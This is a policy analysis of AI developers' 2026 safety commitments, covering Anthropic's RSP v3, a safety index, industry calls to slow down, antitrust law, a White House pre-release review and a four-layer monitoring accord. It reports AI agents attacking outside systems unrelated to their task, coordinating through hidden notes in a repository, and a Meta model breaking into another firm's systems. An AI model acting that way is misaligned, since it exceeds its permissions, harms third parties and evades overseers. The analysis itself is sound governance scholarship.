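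In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to move ahead where doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the British research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

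By changing its old policy openly, Anthropic left the commitment, in the terms used earlier, rather than breaching it. It also left early, since it says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals don't. The change is good evidence that a safety-minded developer expects keeping a unilateral promise to put it at too great a disadvantage against competitors. It is weaker evidence that competition forced the change, because a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could give the same explanation. However, Anthropic also concludes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers, which would limit its own freedom too.

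OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the baseline requirements of California and the European Union, and the company has kept its Preparedness Framework, which sometimes goes further. Gallagher criticises Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its voluntary policy. The split is an understandable response to laws such as New York's, under which a company commits a violation if it fails to follow its published framework. Such laws give companies good reason to put their more ambitious promises in a different document.

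### The safety index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Most of the evidence was public, though five companies also answered a survey. The experts gave a letter grade for each area they covered, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

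| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" refers to plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen and only Meta's had risen.

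According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that few people inside the companies could stop a release against management's wishes. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives.

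The grades are matters of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. A panel with other priorities might have given higher grades for the same evidence. The institute also had to assume that official company reports were true. The finding that companies weakened their pledges depends less on the panel's views, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, because anyone can read the relevant clauses.

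Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls that suit their own purposes, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

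### Which promises the companies kept

Companies most often kept the promises that took little effort or helped sell their products. Every White House signatory described what its models could do, and every one met the promise to join an information-sharing forum simply by belonging to a government-run consortium. Fewer than half could show that they used such a forum to share information about risks. Publishing a safety framework took more work, and five of the seven Seoul signatories in the index have done it.

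Some companies also kept commitments that burdened their operations. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, and built software to block dangerous requests. It later described the burden on its operations as reasonable, but doubted that this would remain true for more capable models. The company kept its rules while the burden was manageable and rewrote them before it became very heavy. Other leading developers also weakened pledges that could become very burdensome, since a promise to pause can keep a product off the market.

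Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the scores in the White House study. Weight security scored lowest, even though model weights are a developer's most valuable property and protecting them serves the company as well as the public. Most likely, companies do protect their weights to some degree but gain little from telling anyone how. It is harder to explain why eight of the 16 signatories scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, which are fairly cheap and help a company improve its product.

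Companies have both dropped and kept voluntary limits on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed bans on military uses of their models, which opened a large market to them. But Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, the company refused and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company can therefore keep a promise even when it loses an important customer by doing so. A pause would be a harder test, because it has no fixed end and every competitor could gain from it.

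## AI companies' 2026 calls to be regulated and to slow down together

Anthropic had concluded that it couldn't hold itself to strict promises that its competitors didn't share, so it had good reason to ask for a law that would bind them all. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for one in June 2026 in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Three months later he asked the industry to slow down together, and within about a day the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, publicly agreed.

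### The June proposal

Anthropic had previously supported laws that required only transparency, such as those in California and New York. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. By 2026 Anthropic's models were good enough at hacking to threaten banks and infrastructure, and Amodei thought it was time for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

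The proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

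This comes close to a release licence because an official could refuse a release. But the proposal has no equivalent of the 2023 memo's licences for chips and training. A company could lawfully train a dangerous model and use it internally, and the security standards would be the main protection against the model's theft. Amodei accepts that governments may need stricter measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

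Other large developers have asked for less or been less specific. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called for a licensing agency in 2023, said in September 2026 that he would welcome a "federal framework" of safety standards, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for federal rules that would override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports independent safety evaluators but doesn't want "a handful of entities" to control AI, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Meta set up a political fund in 2025 to back state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

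### What the leaders endorsed on 12 September

OpenAI had already slowed down by then. During the summer a swarm of its AI agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development, according to the blog Noahpinion.

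In the second week of September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is Amodei's fear that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

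The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
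3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk replied "Dario is right", and notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman went further in a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*, agreeing on the need to "pace the frontier" and promising to give evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

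Only Altman had matched a specific promise, which was to let observers in. None of these replies set a limit on training or a date for one. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training, and Altman made the same distinction a few days later, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026).

### Rivals, China and shareholders

A company can slow down alone, but it may lose customers to competitors that don't, as firm A does in the payoff table. It could also lose much of its lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

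Evaluators inside each company could make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, since rivals would learn of cheating sooner. But the companies would first have to agree on what to limit. In October Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that it would be difficult for all the frontier developers to agree. A cap on training compute would hurt the company with the most chips, while a cap on the use of AI in research would hurt the one that had automated the most work.

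Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that applicants may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Altman's quick promise on evaluators is consistent with Amodei's theory. A long delay would be harder to spread this way, because a competitor that refused to copy it might gain far more in sales than it lost in recruits.

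China's foreign ministry accused American companies of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down, White reports, although its minister of state security had warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. Chinese competition limits how far American companies can slow down together, but if they all slow by the same amount, they keep their positions relative to one another and reduce only their lead over China. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and he wants tighter chip controls to protect the lead. Chinese developers that train on the outputs of American models would presumably slow down somewhat too.

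Investors also put pressure on AI companies, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI put off its offering beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, according to ABC News. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November. When Amodei announced a delay to the next model on 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, after falling below the offer price of $83 the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The announcement evidently didn't drive the share price down, but one morning's trading can't show that investors approved. The delay left Anthropic's current products on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Shareholders might react differently to a delay that lost the company customers.

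### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but they treat a bare agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself, whatever the motive. Executives can go to prison, companies can face criminal fines of $100 million or more, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

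An agreement to train or release models more slowly could count as a limit on output under antitrust law. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. AI companies would be holding back something dangerous rather than a safeguard, but the courts give little weight to that difference. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument and looked only at the ban's effect on competition. AI companies might argue that common safety standards help competition by making customers more willing to buy, but it would be much harder to defend an agreement to delay releases that way.

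Antitrust law still lets any firm slow down on its own, although offering to do so if its rivals follow could look like an invitation to collude. Firms can usually share safety research and draft technical standards together. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law that limits them all, because obeying a statute isn't a private agreement. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News.

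Amodei wants the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies can coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The Justice Department could state in a "business review letter" that it doesn't intend to sue over a planned agreement, but this wouldn't stop lawsuits by customers or states. The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets federal officials sponsor and supervise a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption just for AI safety.

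Constantin says that in Europe companies have nobody to ask for such a waiver. Since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption under EU competition law, although the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable because companies that discuss how fast to train will also learn about one another's products, which could help them keep prices high. Government supervision of the meetings would reduce this risk. Antitrust law is still a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, the kind companies say they can undertake.

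An antitrust exemption wouldn't stop companies from cheating, because it would remove a penalty for cooperating without adding one for defecting. At most it would help indirectly, by making the agreement lawful. Courts won't normally enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, but a lawful agreement could include enforceable damages for breach, much like the binding commitments that Han and colleagues modelled.

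### What the companies did next

Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. It moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models by 30 November. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public three weeks earlier.

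The most direct restraint on recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait that long before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. He called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days wholly inadequate, and a rough calculation supports this. Häggström supposes that AI is six model generations away from a critical level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add up to 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's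 help. If so, even 84 days without any AI assistance would set Anthropic back only about 42 days. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

OpenAI's pause in August kept Astra off the market only briefly. By November an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the strongest publicly available models. That month OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-like access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate, voluntary accord with the White House.

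Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, because a company may have finished training a model before it agreed to slow down. Anthropic, acting alone, made the clearest delay to a future model that autumn.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a broader law than he had in June. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and slower development of frontier AI. He still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

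### Self-interest or a wish to be bound

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Anthropic already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the share offering. According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a harsher charge, accusing Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

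Karpf also objects to letting the industry choose its own overseers. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be outmatched or to end up applying for jobs at the company they monitor. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before Enron collapsed. His objection is a good reason to distrust the voluntary version of Amodei's first step. It applies less to the mandatory version, which Amodei also wants, although the companies could still shape the law to suit themselves.

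A company's request for mandatory testing doesn't settle whether it wants only protection, and neither did Altman's request for a licensing agency. Its position on terms that would burden the leading company is more informative. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposes any weakening of liability for harm and doesn't want compliance with AI regulation to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection would probably ask for the opposite. But the chip controls he supports mainly restrict Chinese competitors. A power to reverse releases would also favour companies that keep their weights private, since nobody can recall published weights. An agency might therefore treat open-weight developers more strictly, which lends some support to Palihapitiya's complaint even if the danger is real.

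A company would show its intentions better by accepting an inspector it did not choose than by publishing an essay. According to White, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, three months after Amodei had called for mandatory outside tests. A company can consistently support a law that it wouldn't follow alone, but submitting a model for testing is probably much less of a burden than pausing, so the decision counts somewhat against Anthropic. Giving evaluators a fixed term and a right to publish their findings would count in its favour, because it couldn't then remove them for an unwelcome report.

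The amendments that a company's lobbyists seek in private would be even more revealing. If Anthropic kept supporting a bill after legislators had lowered the cost for newcomers, put someone else in charge of the tests and raised the penalties for large developers, it would be hard to argue that its support was self-interested. It would be even harder if Anthropic had lost its lead by then and a slowdown would keep it behind.

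## US federal oversight by agreement in 2026

By December 2026 Congress had not passed the binding law that Amodei and others wanted, but the White House had made two agreements with the industry. In August, leading developers accepted a procedure that lets officials examine new models before release. In September, six companies signed a short pledge to monitor and audit themselves. Neither agreement creates a legal duty, but the government has other powers over developers and used one of them that summer.

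### The executive order of June 2026

The first agreement grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. In the same period, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified and, if it did, give the government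 access to it for up to 30 days.

Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The partners get the model before everyone else so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The review is therefore useful even if officials never object to a model. For example, if a new model can find weaknesses in banking software, a bank with early access can fix them before criminals get the model.

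The test covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. Amodei's proposal of the same month would have covered it. Under the order, the review provisions also can't be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or permit, so officials can't use the review to block a release.

### A framework that the public can't read

On 4 August the White House presented the framework to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration doesn't plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it only through leaks and people close to the talks.

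By these accounts, the framework covers closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch.

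Testing a nearly finished model shows officials roughly what customers will get, but it comes too late to prevent harm that the model does during its developer's own tests. OpenAI's researchers traced the attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

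The framework may limit internal use of a model once its review begins. Companies would reportedly have to hold a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it in detail and limit their own employees' access. People outside the talks can't tell whether the limit on employees would cover research. If it did, it could delay a company's use of its newest model by up to 30 days, about twice as long as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.

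Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights fear that the largest companies are shaping the rules in private. They also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, while open-weight developers are unsure whether they can submit theirs. However, being left out also spares them a review that might delay their releases. The government could largely address the second concern by letting any developer submit a model voluntarily.

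Leaving out open-weight models is a more serious problem for safety, since a check before release is most useful for models that nobody can recall. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan says worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review would have had little effect on them anyway.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling", SiliconANGLE reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews publicly.

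Keeping the tests secret is defensible, since a developer could train a model to do well on questions it had seen, and the answers might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the names of the participating companies, the length of the review or what happens when officials find a problem. Before the meeting, even OpenAI's head of global affairs said he wanted "defined criteria, timelines" and a clear process.

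### How voluntary the review was

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic weeks before the framework was due, after Amazon flagged a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards). The government and the industry had no common scale for judging when a jailbreak is severe enough to cause alarm. One person familiar with the dispute thought such a scale might have prevented the controls.

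OpenAI then negotiated with the government before widely releasing its model GPT-5.6. Sam Altman called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, but Axios describes both companies' latest models as getting the go-ahead from the government first.

The government can impose export controls without a company's consent, either keeping a model from foreign customers or requiring a licence for access. A firm can avoid the fines in a voluntary agreement by not signing it, but it can't escape export controls by refusing a voluntary review, which makes refusing much less attractive. In that respect, the threat of export controls worked like a universal regime, at least for American companies with closed models and customers abroad.

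Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained to Nolan's readers of a "de facto licensing regime". The evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim, that the review was probably close to compulsory for OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Axios describes only those two companies' experience, and both cases came before the framework was finished. The government acted against Anthropic over a particular flaw, so its action doesn't show that a company would be punished merely for declining a review. Still, after that episode only a bold company would have released a powerful model without first asking officials what they thought.

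The government would find it much harder to put the same pressure on an open-weight developer, because export rules generally exempt anything published without restriction. A threat also gives a company less certainty than a licence, because a licence applicant can read the conditions and challenge a refusal in court. A company that fears an unannounced export control has to guess what will satisfy several agencies, which Axios found were sometimes at odds with one another. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in late July whether the review was truly voluntary.

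### The accord's four layers

The companies wrote most of the second agreement. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces it to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, helped gather support. Trump and six company leaders signed the agreement at the White House on 29 September, a week after the dinner.

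Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the accord applies to today's models as well as any future system that surpasses humans.

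Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
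3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company wants to keep a model off the internet while testing it. In the first layer, software monitors for outside connections and raises an alarm if it finds one. The internal team then opens a connection to test the alarm, and the outside auditor independently runs a similar check. If the alarm fails, the directors hear about it from people other than the managers who want to launch the model.

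This design is a sensible response to the accidents that led to the accord. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Large companies control their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal checks, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. The law requires these arrangements for companies listed on American stock exchanges, though, and a regulator can punish false accounts.

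Stan reports that the accord has no penalties and no timetable. It gives the government no part in the audits and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Each company chooses its auditor. The fourth layer may also differ between companies. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so even independent directors ultimately depend on him for their seats.

The accord also does not limit the pace of development, although Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed a slowdown 17 days earlier. A company could fully carry out all four layers while training its next model as fast as its chips allow.

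### Who signed and who didn't

| Company | Who signed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei |
| Google | Sundar Pichai |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman |
| xAI | Elon Musk |

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Their reasons are unclear. Microsoft later called for mandatory testing, so it may have found the accord too weak, but either company could just as well have stayed out to avoid the audits.

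The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more than it would in an agreement confined to leading developers, because they are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Of those five, only Google and Meta signed. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it might not have required cloud providers to check their customers. But Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, and if they had signed, the accord could more easily have been extended to the data centres that other developers rent.

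### What "morally binding" can enforce

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". A moral obligation can influence people who take it seriously, and a public signature beside the president's is harder to forget than a line in a company policy. But neither establishes that anyone could detect, attribute, prove and penalise a breach.

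The accord helps most with detecting failures. A company that follows it will have two groups looking for them besides the staff who run the controls. But finding a problem doesn't help much if the people in charge ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee is meant to prevent executives from ignoring such warnings. Outsiders learned of the warnings only because the newspaper had seen company emails, and under the accord they would still depend on leaks.

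Each signatory answers for its own models, but an outside evaluator can make it harder to attribute responsibility for an accident. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test after a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside firm that Meta had brought in, gave the model internet access. Meta and Irregular could each have prevented the accident. If an auditor under the third layer also runs a developer's safety tests, it may end up assessing its own mistakes.

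The accord's wording makes proof harder. It requires "robust" controls without setting a standard for robustness, and the auditor checks whether they are "operating as intended", which lets the company decide what is intended. A company could pass with an alarm that detects only one in ten dangerous connections if that was its target, while a company that aimed for nine in ten and achieved eight could fail. An auditor could criticise a weak design, but the accord doesn't clearly require this. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill this gap if they are specific and published.

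The accord itself carries no penalty. Trump told reporters that when people use frontier models for harm, "we are going to nab them", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That threat is aimed more at criminals who misuse AI than at developers that skip an audit. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated some broken privacy promises as deception. It might be able to treat a false claim to have followed the accord the same way, though it would have to show that the claim misled customers.

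AI companies can also be sued. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer access law, and Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims rest on ordinary law and don't depend on the accord. An audit report about an unrepaired fault could make such a case easier to prove, so a company might fix the fault quickly or show its auditor less.

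OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors, which the company linked to the accord, were a concrete step towards the third layer. The accord may have helped bring about at least some outside scrutiny within two months, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed, because Altman had promised to admit evaluators before the accord existed.

### Senator Warner's AI Safety Board bill

While the companies were signing the accord, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, was trying to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board, give the government 45 days of access to frontier models before release and require developers to report incidents. Unlike the August framework, it would be legally binding, and its testing period would be 50% longer.

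On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner promised to keep trying, but expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections.

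One senator's objection is enough to block the fastest route through the Senate, so it does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. The ordinary route takes longer and usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A bill of this kind therefore needs support from both parties.

Warner had introduced a different bill in July that suggests how penalties might work. Under the Secure A.I. Development Act, developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available, or at least $36.5 million over a year. A leading developer might be able to afford that, but the total would keep rising until the company complied or withdrew the model, whereas New York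 caps its fines.

Other members of Congress were working on broader measures. Trahan co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under civilian control. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models would make the bill a licensing system in substance. The draft would also override state AI laws, so states could no longer compensate if the federal agency was reluctant to use its powers.

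### Whether agreement helps or delays a law

The strongest practical argument for the administration's approach is its speed. The agencies had about two months to produce the framework, and the accord took about a week. Congress has tried and failed for years to pass a comprehensive AI safety law, and according to the 2023 licensing memo, even conditions on federal contracts would take at least two years. Because models are already breaking into outside systems, a modest check this autumn may prevent more harm than a better one in 2029. However, the accord was quick to write partly because it left out the difficult parts.

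A second argument for relying on the companies is their expertise. Trump said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, and he has a point, because the companies know their own systems best. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. But the shortage is partly the government's choice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, has an operating budget of $15 million a year, and the Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million to carry out its duties under Trump's own AI plan. The $69 million gap is less than a third of the yearly budget of the agency that runs export controls. More money wouldn't solve the recruitment problem immediately, but the government has hardly tested how much it would help.

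Agreements can also prepare the way for a law. Cato's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Legislators could learn from a year of audits what auditors can find, how long audits take and what they cost. But they would need to see the results, which no company has promised to publish.

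In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written shortly before the accord, Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman who opposed AI licences, argued that self-regulation isn't enough either. He wants AI laboratories to make decisions in the public interest. A company's auditors and directors normally answer to the company, and nothing in the accord changes that. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further, and wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The weakness of all four layers is that they help a company notice a danger but don't reduce what it loses by stopping while competitors carry on.

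The agreements could also make a law less likely by relieving the pressure for one. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg had started the accord, said new technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's ideas for legislation. But Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". There is no evidence that the accord caused Cruz's objection, which came the same day, and Trump had opposed new rules well before it.

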